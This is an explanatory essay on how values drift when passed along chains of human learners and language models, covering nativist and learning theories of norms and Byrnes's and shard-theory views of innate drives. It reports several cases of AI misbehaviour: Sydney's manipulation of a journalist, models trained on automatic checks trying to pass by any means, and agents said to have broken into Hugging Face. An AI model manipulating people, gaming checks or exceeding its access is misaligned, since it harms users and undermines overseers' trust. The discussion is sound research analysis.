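People pass on moral ideas through stories as well as rules. In 2019, researchers tested whether moral content helps a story survive retelling. They wrote pairs of short stories, each with a moral and a non-moral version. In one pair, Nigel returns to his bicycle to find that a thorn has punctured the tyre or, in the moral version, that somebody has slashed it. The stories passed along ten chains of four people, and each person read the previous person's version and typed it out from memory.

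The moral versions survived no better than the others overall. However, people passed on more of a story's original content the more morally good a separate group rated it. Moral badness gave no such advantage. A second experiment, with 12 chains of three people, found the same pattern. It also measured participants' palm sweat, a sign of arousal, as they read. People passed on somewhat less of the more arousing stories, so arousal does not explain why morally good stories survived better.

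The morally good stories were apparently not easier to remember either, as they had no advantage in a supplementary study in which people only had to recall the same stories. The researchers suggest that participants, who knew that a stranger would read their version, took more care over stories that reflected well on them. If so, morally good stories can do better in a chain because people want to make a good impression, even if virtue matters no more to them than vice. The samples were small, with 76 people in the two experiments, most of them women.

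This could slightly help a machine that learns from human text, because people would preserve descriptions of good conduct more fully than those of bad conduct. It could also mislead the machine about how people actually behave, or about which values they act on when nobody is watching.

### Whether the chains measure values

A critic could say that none of these experiments concerns values. Participants had to remember dozens of pairs, reproduce a story or shorten a warning, so the chains may mostly reflect what people forget and how they abbreviate. A participant can agree that Glerks punish berry-eaters without thinking that Glerks should, and nobody had to give anything up for a principle.

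Drift does not require forgetting. *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning* (Griffiths, Christian and Kalish, 2006) reports experiments in which participants saw two members of an imaginary species of amoeba, alongside all 15 groups of four amoebae that included both. They picked the group they thought was the species, and the computer drew their next pair of examples from that group, so each participant formed their own chain. The researchers excluded 48 of the 117 participants, who seemed to be answering at random. Whatever group their chains started with, the rest came to favour groups defined by a single feature, such as a round nucleus, which other experiments have found are the easiest for people to learn. Because the examples and the possible groups were on screen together, participants had nothing to remember, and the drift came from the ambiguity of the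 examples.

The loss can also affect what people do as well as their wording. In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (Yu and Thompson, 2026), 1,348 people played a game for money in pairs. On each turn, both players chose a space in a virtual car park without seeing the other's choice. They paid a high price if they picked the same space and got a discount if they picked different spaces of the same colour. Earlier players had worked out good conventions by talking. In one convention, one player takes the cheapest space of a colour that appears at least twice, the other takes the next cheapest, and they swap roles each turn. Every new player learned one of three such conventions and had to show they understood it by correctly predicting most of the original players' moves.

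Some players then met a partner who had learned the same convention, and others met a partner who had learned a different one. In half of the conditions, the pair could chat for up to five minutes halfway through. Among pairs who could chat, 59% of those with the same convention and 52% of those with different ones went on to play by a convention they had learned. Without a chat, the figures were 24% and 11%. Pairs with different conventions who did well without talking often simplified the conventions by dropping the turn-taking, so one player always got the better space.

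Yu and Thompson identified the conventions from the players' choices, so this was a change in behaviour. The fairer conventions in this game were also more complicated, so the result shows that a fair arrangement can disappear when it is harder to coordinate on, even though everybody has understood it. It doesn't show that people care little about fairness. The experiment followed only one step of inheritance, and the players were trying to save money, so it tests how well norms last more than how strongly people feel morally bound by them.

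The best reply to the critic is that people can learn one another's values only through words and actions. If a parent believes that a rule has an exception but never mentions it or acts on it, the child can't learn the exception from that parent. Changes in wording and behaviour therefore matter for transmission even when the speaker's own values stay the same.

This reply doesn't make the experiments a good guide to how fast real values drift. A child sees years of behaviour from many people and gets corrected, and more evidence at each step slows the drift. People also resist changes to principles they are committed to, but participants had no reason to resist changes to what they learned about Glerks. The experiments support the claim that ordinary human teaching and learning shift content in predictable directions, but they provide little evidence about how much of a deeply held value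 would be lost in a generation.

### Which values a faithful learner should end up with

A machine with exactly human biases that replaced one participant in each of these chains would help turn random data into a stereotype and a warning into a prohibition. It would imitate a human learner perfectly but would not preserve what the first participant knew. When human learners drift from the source, faithful transmission could mean keeping the source's values or reaching the values that human learners would have reached.

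One can reasonably defend human learners even though they change the values they are taught. Few people expect children to hold their great-grandparents' values unchanged, and many are glad that they don't. A machine that preserved one generation's values exactly would also preserve its prejudices. It also seems unfair to call a machine unfaithful for changing a value as any human pupil would have.

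However, the theorem about chains implies that a machine could meet this standard without transmitting anyone's values. A long enough chain of human learners ends at their prior whatever the source taught, so a machine that happened to have the human prior could meet the standard perfectly without ever having observed human behaviour.

Human learners with the same biases don't always reach the same values either. Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017), in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, taught 150 people a small artificial language in which two plural endings, "fip" and "tay", alternated unpredictably. In chains where each person learned from one predecessor, a regular system soon developed, such as one ending for cows and another for pigs. This happened more slowly when each person learned from two predecessors, because the accidental patterns in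 one person's speech partly cancelled those in the other's. Smith and colleagues conclude that a population can amplify a weak bias or hide a strong one, depending on how people learn from one another. In the parking game, too, whether people kept or lost most conventions depended on a short conversation. Any claim about what human learners would have reached must therefore specify how many teachers they had and whether they could talk, and there is no obviously correct choice.

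How the values changed also matters. The later Glerk parents came to expect punishment for eating berries because someone before them had shortened a sentence, not because anyone had persuaded them that it was deserved. They might well have dropped the idea if they had seen the original text. People who change their minds after hearing an argument or learning a new fact, by contrast, can say what convinced them.

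For these reasons, it is better to judge transmission against the source's values, on new cases as well as familiar ones. Human learners are still a useful comparison. If a chain of people loses a value as quickly as a chain of machines does, the machines' unusual biases are probably not to blame. The people who held the value could still reasonably object to its loss.

This standard allows values to change. The people a machine learns from can revise their values while they are alive, and a faithful learner should then follow the revision. A useful test is whether the people who held the earlier value would accept the change if they knew how it had come about. A community that gives up a food taboo after the famine behind it ends would probably pass, but the Glerks' punishments probably would not. Partington and colleagues make the related point that rules are easier to abandon once everyone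 has forgotten their purpose, which is good if the rules are no longer useful but bad if they protect something important, such as democratic institutions.

The test is hard to apply to people who have died, or to a community that disagrees about the change. The source's values are also partly a product of earlier drift, since every community learned from a long chain of earlier learners. We can use those values to define faithful transmission, but that doesn't settle whether they deserve to be passed on.

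By this standard, humanlike biases have mixed effects. They help a learner extend a few examples to new cases, because the people who gave the examples would extend them similarly. But they make transmission less faithful when a value goes against people's inclinations or depends on something people tend to leave out, such as the reason for a rule. In those cases, a learner that always passed on the reason with the rule would be more faithful than a human one.

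People can also reduce drift without changing their biases, by passing on more than examples. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) builds on an idea that Beppu and Griffiths introduced in 2009. Suppose each learner gathers its own evidence and then passes its full posterior to the next learner, which uses it as a prior. The chain then learns as much as a single learner who had seen all the evidence, and the original prior counts only once.

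In the example of the two norms for sharing food, learners start at 4 to 1 in favour of equal shares, and each case that fits sharing by need shifts the odds ninefold towards that norm. If three learners in a row each see one such case and each passes the updated odds to the next, the third ends at about 182 to 1 in favour of sharing by need. People can't report their beliefs this precisely, and even a small loss at each step can stop knowledge from accumulating. But an explanation, or five minutes of conversation, conveys part of what an example or command alone leaves out.

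## Whether human values depend on innate human drives

Partington and colleagues leave open whether people's bias towards hearing a bare command as a rule comes from an evolved faculty or from learning in general. The answer matters in practice for machines because developers can supply experience much more easily than they can rebuild an evolved faculty that nobody fully understands. A machine may also need more than rules. A learner could work out exactly which rules a community follows and have no inclination to follow them, so motives may need a separate explanation.

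### Inherited equipment for norms

Moral nativists hold that people are born with mental equipment specialised for morality. John Mikhail, who models his theory on Chomsky's linguistics, argues in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011) that people have a "moral grammar", a complex set of moral rules and ideas that works mostly outside their awareness.

A related theory covers norms of every kind, including manners and dress. Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed its standard form in 2006, and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes describes and criticises it in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023). In this model, one inherited mechanism detects signs of a norm in other people's behaviour and infers what the norm requires. Another stores the norm and makes people want to comply with it and to punish those who don't. Culture supplies at least most of the content, so the theory allows norms about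 matters such as cousin marriage or wearing hats to differ between societies.

Nativists point out that norms seem to exist in all human cultures and appear early in life. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something differently from an adult, and six-year-olds will give up something of their own to punish someone who divides resources unequally between two other people. Adults cooperate with strangers in anonymous games played only once, and they tip in restaurants they will never visit again. Nativists conclude that people follow norms as ends in themselves.

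Heyes doubts that any of this requires genes for handling norms. In her account, people inherit general learning processes that serve many purposes in many species, and these produce much of our unreflective compliance with norms. She calls the ability to reason and talk about norms a "cognitive gadget", which children build through social interaction from their abilities to reason and to understand other minds. She wants the two camps to test their theories against each other, which they have rarely done, and she doesn't claim to have shown that hers is right.

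The evidence for nativism is weaker than it looks, because a three-year-old has already had three years of correction, and a practice can be universal when every society faces the same problem. But Heyes's account also has a gap. A review of her earlier book, *Cognitive Gadgets*, asks how an infant with a few social preferences and general abilities could acquire the full range of human skills from ambiguous evidence. The philosopher Jesse Prinz has a different objection to nativism, writing in *Is Morality Innate?* that it "oversells human decency, and undersells human potential".

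### How general learning could produce a moral distinction

Nativists rely heavily on distinctions that children draw, apparently without being taught. Most people, for instance, think a rule against stealing forbids them to steal but doesn't require them to prevent other people's thefts. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Shaun Nichols, Shikhar Kumar and colleagues explain such distinctions by the "size principle", which psychologists also use to explain how people learn words. When two hypotheses both fit the examples, and one covers only some of the cases that the other covers, the smaller one is more probable.

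The philosopher Joshua May illustrates the principle with dice in his *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023). A friend chooses a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it 12 times, and every roll is below six. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but each particular number has a probability of 1/6 on the six-sided die and only 1/10 on the ten-sided one. If these two dice were equally likely at the start, the odds in favour of the six-sided die are now (10/6)¹², or about 459 to 1.

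The same reasoning applies to the scope of a rule. A narrow rule forbids stealing, while a wide rule forbids both stealing and letting others steal. Suppose that acts of stealing make up half of the violations under the wide rule, and that adults pick their examples at random from all the violations there are. After a child has heard of n violations, all of them acts,

odds of the narrow rule over the wide rule = prior odds × 2ⁿ

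Five examples turn even odds into 32 to 1 against the wide rule. These examples fit both hypotheses, but unlike the shared objects in the "Gavagai" problem, they still help the learner choose between them. The wide rule spreads its probability over more kinds of violation, so the absence of any example of letting someone steal is evidence against it. If an adult then blames somebody for failing to stop a thief, the odds shift back towards the wide rule.

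People seem to generalise in this way. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the experiments, reports that participants learned a rule from examples in which someone's action caused an outcome. The participants extended the rule to other actions and outcomes, but not to people who failed to prevent an outcome.

The calculation depends on why adults choose the examples they do. If they mention acts only because acts are easier to notice, a child would hear the same examples under either rule, and the examples wouldn't change the odds. May reports that adults often tell children only what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. This fits the size principle but doesn't show that the examples are a random sample.

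The size principle also seems too weak to explain how quickly people reach the narrow rule. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, note that participants in the earlier experiments needed only one example. In the calculation above, one example gives odds of only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people expect a new rule to concern acts because most of the rules they have learned do, rather than because of an innate bias. Such an expectation is a learned prior, which a machine could acquire from the same rules. People who grew up with mostly wide rules should then expect a new rule to be wide.

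May accepts much of this but thinks it leaves a good deal out. Many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, so a theory has to explain wide rules as well as narrow ones. Parents also rarely spell out the exceptions to a rule. May thinks people learn these partly from experience, for example by finding that some white lies don't hurt them. A nativist could add that the size principle only explains how a child chooses between hypotheses, so the child must already have concepts such as intention and cause and be considering both a narrow and a wide rule.

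None of these experiments can show where moral motivation comes from, because everyone in them already had human motives. May reports that Nichols doesn't think natural emotions can explain moral motivation. If learning a rule were enough to make someone want to follow it, a machine that inferred the right rules would need nothing more to be motivated to follow them. The experiments don't show whether a learner without human motives would be.

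### Steering circuits in the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks that human motives come from the brain's innate rewards. He calls the part of the brain that learns from scratch the Learning Subsystem. In *Two subsystems*, which he revised in January 2026, he puts it at more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It is mostly fixed by evolution, and it supplies the rewards that shape what the other part learns. His *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* argues that all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from these rewards. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

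But genes can't specify in advance which brain cells will come to represent a friend or a colleague. The magazine Asterisk gives the example of someone who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, even though the steering circuits have no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that other circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict how the steering circuits will respond. Babies, for example, laugh when they sense slight danger but are basically safe, as when someone tickles them. An assessor learns which thoughts tend to accompany laughter, and over the years more abstract situations, such as a joke or an awkward silence, come to trigger laughter too.

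Byrnes gives his fullest account of the social rewards in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026). "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" is the same response when the friend is thinking about you, and it develops into pride, a self-image and a wish to live up to social norms. Byrnes thinks sympathy alone would be dangerous in a very powerful machine, which might keep everyone drugged and blissful. He expects pride in being honest and helpful, and in respecting what other people want, to counteract this.

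Some findings in neuroscience broadly fit Byrnes's theory. Asterisk cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory would put evolution's detailed instructions. It also describes how, as young songbirds learn to sing, their dopamine cells respond when a note comes closer to the song they remember from an older bird, so an innate drive can make use of something learned. However, this evidence doesn't show that sympathy and approval work as Byrnes suggests, and Asterisk notes that he has not fully worked out the biology or the algorithms.

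In a comment under *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (August 2026), Byrnes also makes a simpler argument that innate drives must be critical because plenty of sociopaths grow up in loving families. If he is right about those families, good examples aren't enough to produce good motives. But the comparison doesn't identify the cause, which could be a missing reward, a difference in learning, or experiences outside the family.

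He doesn't recommend copying human drives exactly. He would leave out the drives that make people enjoy their enemies' suffering and pick fights with them. He also warns that human drives have always operated in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, so the same drives might lead to different behaviour in a machine. On his view, a machine needs some humanlike rewards, but a perfect copy of human nature would be neither necessary nor safe.

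### Simple rewards and ordinary learning

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, makes the innate part simpler. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre CHAI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward centre, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. Repeated rewards build a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. A person's values are the collection of these shards, so they can vary between situations.

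Pope holds that innate drives matter to human values, although people sometimes take shard theory to mean that they hardly do. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), he argues that a person's values depend on their learning process, reward circuitry and environment, and that evolution affects values only by shaping the first two. When a commenter asked about a snake with human intelligence that grew up in human society, Pope replied that it would probably learn to value very different things because it wouldn't have humanlike reward circuitry.

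Pope and Byrnes therefore agree that innate rewards matter, and disagree mainly about how many there are and how detailed they must be. According to Asterisk, Byrnes thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, each trained by its own signal. If shard theorists are right that a few simple rewards are enough, developers have much less to reproduce.

The smile example shows why this question is hard to settle. It assumes that a friend's smile is already rewarding. If that response is innate, it closely resembles Byrnes's Sympathy Reward. If people learn it, perhaps because smiling adults fed and comforted them as infants, it comes from years of needing care. A machine with equally simple rewards but no such need might never learn to enjoy a smile.

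In a more recent interview, on the podcast AXRP in 2023, Pope said that the best way to give AI human values is to have it form them, as far as possible, by the process that forms them in people. He compares this to copying a painting. A photograph captures the colours more accurately, but a person who paints a copy may also reproduce the texture of the brushwork and the smell of the paint, even if nobody asked for them. He prefers to repeat the process because we can't list everything we value.

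He also thinks developers are already close to doing so. He says the brain learns mostly by predicting its sensory input and to a lesser extent from reward, and that developers train language models in roughly the same way. The analogy with painting is a good reason to prefer a humanlike process when we are unsure what we value. But a painter who used a different kind of paint would miss the smell, and we don't know which features of human development correspond to the paint. If social rewards do, using similar methods of prediction won't make up for their absence.

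### Human text as a record of human biases

A machine might not need the drives, because people who had them wrote the text it learns from. To predict that text well, a model has to reproduce the pattern of human judgements, whatever produced them. The forum post *Alignment is proven tractable* argues that language models have overturned the old assumption that people could never convey their intentions and values to a computer. It adds that the problem is now tractable but not solved. Nichols's account of childhood gives some support to the view that a machine could learn values from text. May reports that, according to Nichols, children learn most moral rules because adults tell them the rules. Text is also full of people stating rules.

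Byrnes accepts part of this argument. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), he writes that systems trained by imitation aren't ruthless by default, because the people they imitate aren't. Prediction and action are much more closely linked in a language model than in a person. The model's prediction of the next word also becomes its output, whereas someone who predicts that a colleague will lie doesn't become any more inclined to lie.

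Representing a value is different from holding it. If a value is a disposition to judge and choose, a model holds one only if it guides the model's choices across many situations. A model that can continue an honest person's speech and a swindler's equally well represents both sets of values, and something else has to determine which it acts on. Byrnes's essay on loss functions describes Sydney, a chatbot Microsoft released in the Bing search engine in 2023. He says its developers trained it purely by imitation. Its replies were proud and jealous, and it tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Byrnes says that imitation can reproduce any human vice, though a commenter objected that this doesn't explain why Sydney behaved so much worse than other models of the time.

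Later training can also change a model's behavior without removing its knowledge. Developers increasingly reward models for passing automatic checks, such as tests of computer code. Byrnes argues that this makes models try to pass by any means, citing as an example the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A model trained this way may still accurately predict that people would condemn what it does. Byrnes limits his claims to how models behave and leaves aside whether they have deeper motives.

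People can also represent a norm without being motivated to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020; revised 2025) separates norms that people have internalised from those they merely avow. It cites research suggesting that people may need self-control to break a norm they have internalised, such as keeping promises. This suggests a way to study whether a model holds a value, since a model that does should act against it only under some pressure, even when nobody appears to be watching.

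Text records more than people deliberately state. In the AXRP interview, Pope considers how people would plan to get someone's mother out of a burning building. They think of firefighters, not of an explosion that throws her body clear. Hardly anyone writes down that she should come out alive, but almost every rescue story is written on that assumption, and a good predictor would learn it.

Other norms probably leave fewer written traces. Heyes mentions how much eye contact to make with a superior, which most people would struggle to explain even though they notice when someone gets it wrong. Writers also choose what to record, and the experiments with moral stories suggest that they may take more care over material that reflects well on them. So a model could learn accurately what people write about values and still have a distorted picture of the values themselves.

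New situations are harder, because a record contains only judgements that people have already made. People can consult their own reactions to something unfamiliar, but a model has to extrapolate from old judgements using its own biases. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) applies this to Claude. It grants that Claude currently behaves in a fairly human way, but argues that further training would force the model to work out how a superintelligent Claude would behave. It argues that the model's answer might not be what people would want on reflection, because the model's extrapolation and human reflection have different inductive biases.

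May gives an example of a change in values that such extrapolation would have to capture. Americans of many ages, ethnic groups and religions became more accepting of gay people within a few decades. He thinks this was partly because they already loved children, friends and colleagues who then came out, and had to reconcile that love with their disapproval. Most of them resolved the conflict in favour of the people they loved. A model trained only on earlier text might have found the same inconsistency, but would have had no attachment of its own to help determine which attitude to revise.

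In the discussion under his February essay, Byrnes extends the point with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years sealed in a box, left to invent new sciences. They would need some way to keep good ideas and discard bad ones, and he argues that only selection by results would work for that long. The influence of the original human text would gradually fade, much as the influence of the first teacher's data does in a transmission chain.

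A commenter replied that people also select ideas by their results without becoming ruthless, and that models might learn this restraint by imitating people. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not the general learning process that leads from one to the other. Whether he is right is an empirical question. Even if he is, models could continue to consult living people, which the box rules out.

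### What each side would expect to observe

The positions lead to different predictions, although their authors state only some of them:

| Position | What it leads one to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral nativism | A general learner with only a child's evidence misses some moral distinctions that children draw | Such a learner draws them all |
| Nichols and colleagues | A general learner draws the same distinctions, and expects wide rules if it has mostly seen wide rules | It fails when it learns under the same conditions as a child |
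| Heyes | The ability to reason about norms varies with the social interaction children receive | It develops normally with very little interaction |
| Byrnes | Without social rewards, a powerful learner trained mainly on results predicts what people want but exploits them when it can gain | Such a learner stays considerate when it could safely exploit people |
| Shard theory | A few simple rewards and a humanlike environment produce recognisably human values | Human values appear only after designers add many specific social rewards |
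| Values from text | A good predictor also acts on human judgements in situations nobody has written about | Its predictions stay accurate but make little difference to its choices |

May points out that AI could test Nichols's account, because if machines failed to learn moral rules under the conditions children face, that would be evidence against it. Today's large language models are a poor test because they see far more text than any child, including explicit discussions of the difference between doing harm and allowing it. A fair experiment would limit a model to roughly what a child hears. Even then, failure might only show that the model lacked the sights and experiences that help children understand what adults say.

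Language models are not a clean test of Byrnes's theory either. His July 2026 essay *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* argues that they still get most of their abilities from imitation, not reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by reward. He can therefore explain their good behaviour without giving up the claim that drives are essential in other kinds of machine. But researchers could already check a rule of thumb from his essay on loss functions: the more developers use a given kind of training signal, the more they get of the misbehaviour that goes with it.

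Researchers could test this by giving copies of one base model increasing amounts of training rewarded by automatic checks, with no other training in good conduct. They would then measure how well each copy predicts human judgements and how far it acts on them when it could gain by ignoring them. If prediction stayed accurate while conduct got steadily worse, the values learned from text would have been too weak to withstand the new rewards. If conduct held up, Byrnes would have to explain how a learner with no social drives had kept humanlike restraint under rewards that didn't depend on it.

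## Transmission experiments with language models

Psychologists use transmission chains to find out what biases people bring to a task, and the same method works with language models. In most of these experiments, the model's weights stay fixed, and each round is a new conversation in which the model reads the previous round's output. The model learns only in context, meaning that the text it has just read affects its answers.

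The text changes along such a chain, but the model's weights don't, so its own values can't have drifted. If a story becomes gloomier, for example, that doesn't show that any model has come to hold gloomier views. The direction of the change can still be evidence about the model's learned prior, and the text can also guide a later model that acts on it.

### Estimating a model's prior

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) estimated the prior of OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. They used chains of prompts, in which each answer shaped the next prompt. In one task, they told the model a man's age and asked how long he would live. If it answered 80, a computer picked a random age between 1 and 80, and only that age carried over to the next round. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds.

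The end point should reveal the prior for the reason Griffiths and Kalish gave. Suppose a model's prior gives equal probability to two lifespans, 60 and 80, and none to any other. If a man's age is picked at random from his lifespan, it has a 1 in 60 chance of being 50 if he lives to 60 and a 1 in 80 chance if he lives to 80. The odds are 4 to 3 in favour of 60, so a sampling learner that sees an age of 50 answers 60 with probability 0.57 and 80 with probability 0.43.

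After an answer of 60, the next age is always 60 or less, so the model switches to 80 with probability 0.43. After an answer of 80, the next age is 60 or less with probability 0.75, and the model then switches to 60 with probability 0.57, so the overall probability of switching is also 0.43. Switches in both directions are therefore equally common when half the answers are 60 and half are 80, as in the prior.

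This argument requires the model to sample its answers from a posterior. Zhu and Griffiths therefore set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to 1, so that it chose each word with the probability it had computed. They also had to assume that in-context learning resembles Bayesian inference. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) supports this for networks trained on mixtures of simple tasks, whose behaviour matched that of ideal Bayesian learners in three settings. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) develops a similar account for large language models. Neither result guarantees that a chatbot samples from a posterior when someone asks it about lifespans.

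Zhu and Griffiths chose tasks that psychologists had already used to estimate human priors. Six of them concerned everyday quantities: lifespans, film earnings, the length of poems, the reigns of pharaohs, film running times and baking times for cakes. GPT-4's most common answers matched people's in all six, but the distributions sometimes differed, most clearly for the pharaohs. People tend to overestimate those reigns because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt. GPT-4's answers were more accurate, which shows that a prior learned from text can be less humanlike because it is better informed.

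In another task, GPT-4 estimated how strongly a protein and background causes activated DNA fragments. It based its estimates on how many of 16 fragments became active without the protein and how many of another 16 did with it. After seven or eight rounds, the chains settled on a pattern that resembled the human one.

The researchers tested the elicited causal prior by using it to predict GPT-4's answers to new problems. For proteins that activate genes, its predictions correlated with the answers at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior, which treats all causal strengths as equally likely. For proteins that suppress genes, the correlations were 0.79 for the elicited prior and 0.72 for the uniform prior, though the uniform prior had a slightly smaller average error. The elicited prior was therefore only a modest improvement on the uniform one.

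All the comparisons with people were made by eye, because the human results were available only as graphs. They also concerned only beliefs about facts. Applying the method to values would be harder, because the computer has to generate the data that a holder of each value would produce. There is no agreed formula for how often a fair person acts unfairly, as there is for drawing a random age from a lifespan.

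### Chains that settle on a false prior

In the remaining task of that comparison, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. The computer used this prediction to generate the next ten flips. Over the rounds, the predictions clustered near 0 and 100 heads. People show a similar pattern in such tasks, so Zhu and Griffiths counted this as another match. Taken literally, however, the result means that GPT-4 expected most coins to land always on heads or always on tails.

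Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose a model always repeats the proportion it saw, so after seeing seven heads in ten flips it predicts 70 in 100. The next ten flips might by chance contain six heads or eight, and the model then repeats that proportion. The proportion changes from round to round until it reaches zero or ten heads, where it stays, because a coin that always lands heads can't produce a tail. These end points are sinks of the kind Griffiths and Kalish described.

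The average number of heads across many such chains doesn't change from round to round, so

chance of ending at all heads = share of heads at the start

If a model merely repeats the proportions it is shown, chains that start with three heads in ten end at all heads 30% of the time and at all tails 70% of the time. An observer could mistake this for a strong prior favoring biased coins, but it reflects only the starting point and chance. Zhu and Griffiths started their chains from coins with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. From those starting points, such a model would have produced roughly equal numbers of chains ending at all heads and all tails, and more than half of its chains would have reached one of these extremes within 12 rounds.

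The coin chains had settled after one round according to the convergence test, but the answers kept spreading outwards. The test is good at detecting a general shift up or down but can miss a symmetrical spread.

Cui and Yu propose starting chains from different values and comparing where they end. If the model samples from a posterior, the starting value shouldn't affect where the chain ends. They tested six models from 2024, all at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o mini behaved almost exactly as the formula predicts, so where its chains ended depended on where they started. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around half heads from every starting value, and Llama 3.1 70B settled on low proportions of heads. None of these three produced the clusters at both extremes that GPT-4 did.

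GPT-4o's chains ended at all heads wherever they started. Cui and Yu found that the model avoided predicting zero heads, which left all heads as the only place where a chain could get stuck. They therefore don't take the result as evidence that the model's prior favors two-headed coins. Chains can reach the same end point from every start even if that end point isn't the prior.

A chain can also mislead by showing the centre of a model's prior but not its spread. Suppose a model thinks most men die between 60 and 100 but always gives its best single guess, which is 80 for anyone under 75. Almost every answer in the chain will be 80, whatever the starting age. In Cui and Yu's lifespan task, all six models ended with similar distributions from every start, so those estimates are more secure than the ones for coins. They didn't retest GPT-4 itself, so the original coin result remains in doubt,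 but we don't know whether GPT-4 always gave its best single guess.

An attempt to measure moral preferences would have the same problem. As with the maximising learners described earlier, the chains would show which norm a model prefers but not how strongly.

### What models keep in stories

Story chains allow a more direct comparison with people. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT materials from five earlier studies of people. They asked it to shorten each story, then gave it each shortened version with the same request, for three rounds. Each experiment had five chains.

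The model favoured the same kinds of content as people had. It kept about six percentage points more of the details that fitted gender stereotypes than of the details that didn't, and 12 points more of the negative events in a story than of the positive ones. The advantage was 32 points for social information, such as a student's affair with a professor, and 52 points for warnings of danger in a product report. In a fifth experiment, based on creation myths, it favoured negative, social and biologically strange details, such as hairs that turned into spiders. It also tended to interpret ambiguous events negatively. When a man took an old woman's bag, the retelling usually made him a thief rather than a helper.

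The model's biases differed slightly from people's. People had retained gossip and other social information about equally well, whereas the model retained gossip better. In the human chains, details that contradicted stereotypes survived better at first, and details that fit them survived better later. The model retained the details that fit stereotypes better from the first round. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that human biases of this kind come partly from evolved habits of attention and memory, while the model's come from text that people with those habits wrote and passed on.

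Most of the change happened in the first round, as in the human experiments. A single summary would have revealed these biases almost as well as a chain. The results concern which details survive in a text, and the model could favour a stereotype in its summaries without endorsing it when asked.

### Where the texts end up

Longer chains show where texts eventually settle. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 1,800 chains of 50 rounds with six models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama 3. Each chain started with one of 20 human-written texts and used one of three instructions throughout: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Software scored the results for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

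The researchers looked for attractors, meaning values towards which texts move from many starting points. For each property they fitted a straight line:

value after 50 rounds = I + s × value at the start

The attractor's position is I / (1 − s), and its strength is 1 − |s|. For example, if positivity runs from −1 to 1 and a model's line has I = 0.3 and s = 0.4, the attractor is at 0.5 with a strength of 0.6. A text that starts at −1 reaches −0.1 after 50 rounds and, if the same line still holds, 0.26 after 100.

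Toxicity had the strongest attractors, with texts quickly becoming almost entirely inoffensive. Attraction also depended heavily on the instruction. It was weakest when models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, stronger when they took inspiration from it, and strongest when they continued it. One would expect this ordering if a learned prior fills in whatever the instruction and the source leave open.

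The models differed in how strongly they changed texts and in which direction. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model tended to make texts shorter, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral made them longer. With both Llama models, texts split into two groups, one with high positivity and one with low. The method fits a straight line, which can describe only one attractor, so it misses part of this pattern.

Perez and colleagues also compared two models with their base versions. Fine-tuning strengthened the attraction towards low toxicity but weakened it for reading difficulty. It moved the attractor upwards for difficulty and downwards for length, but hardly moved it for toxicity or positivity. Fine-tuning therefore changed how strongly texts moved towards low toxicity more than it changed where they ended up.

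When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B produced less toxic texts than the smaller Llama model in the first round, but after nine rounds the Llama model's texts were much less toxic than Mistral's. Developers might therefore want to test more than a single reply. However, all these scores measure wording, so they can miss a cruel recommendation that is politely worded.

### How far the instructions produce the result

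*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of social simulations with language models, reran an earlier telephone game in which 15 language-model agents were told to relay a message "as accurately as possible". Without that phrase, the message's meaning drifted from the original faster. Chains told to be as inaccurate as possible did not differ significantly from chains given no instruction about accuracy.

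That last comparison shows that good copying in the original experiment depended partly on the request for it. The result was close to the usual threshold for significance, so it doesn't show that models distort messages by default as badly as they can on purpose. The request may also explain some of the apparent loss of information in other chains, since asking a model to shorten a story means asking it to leave things out.

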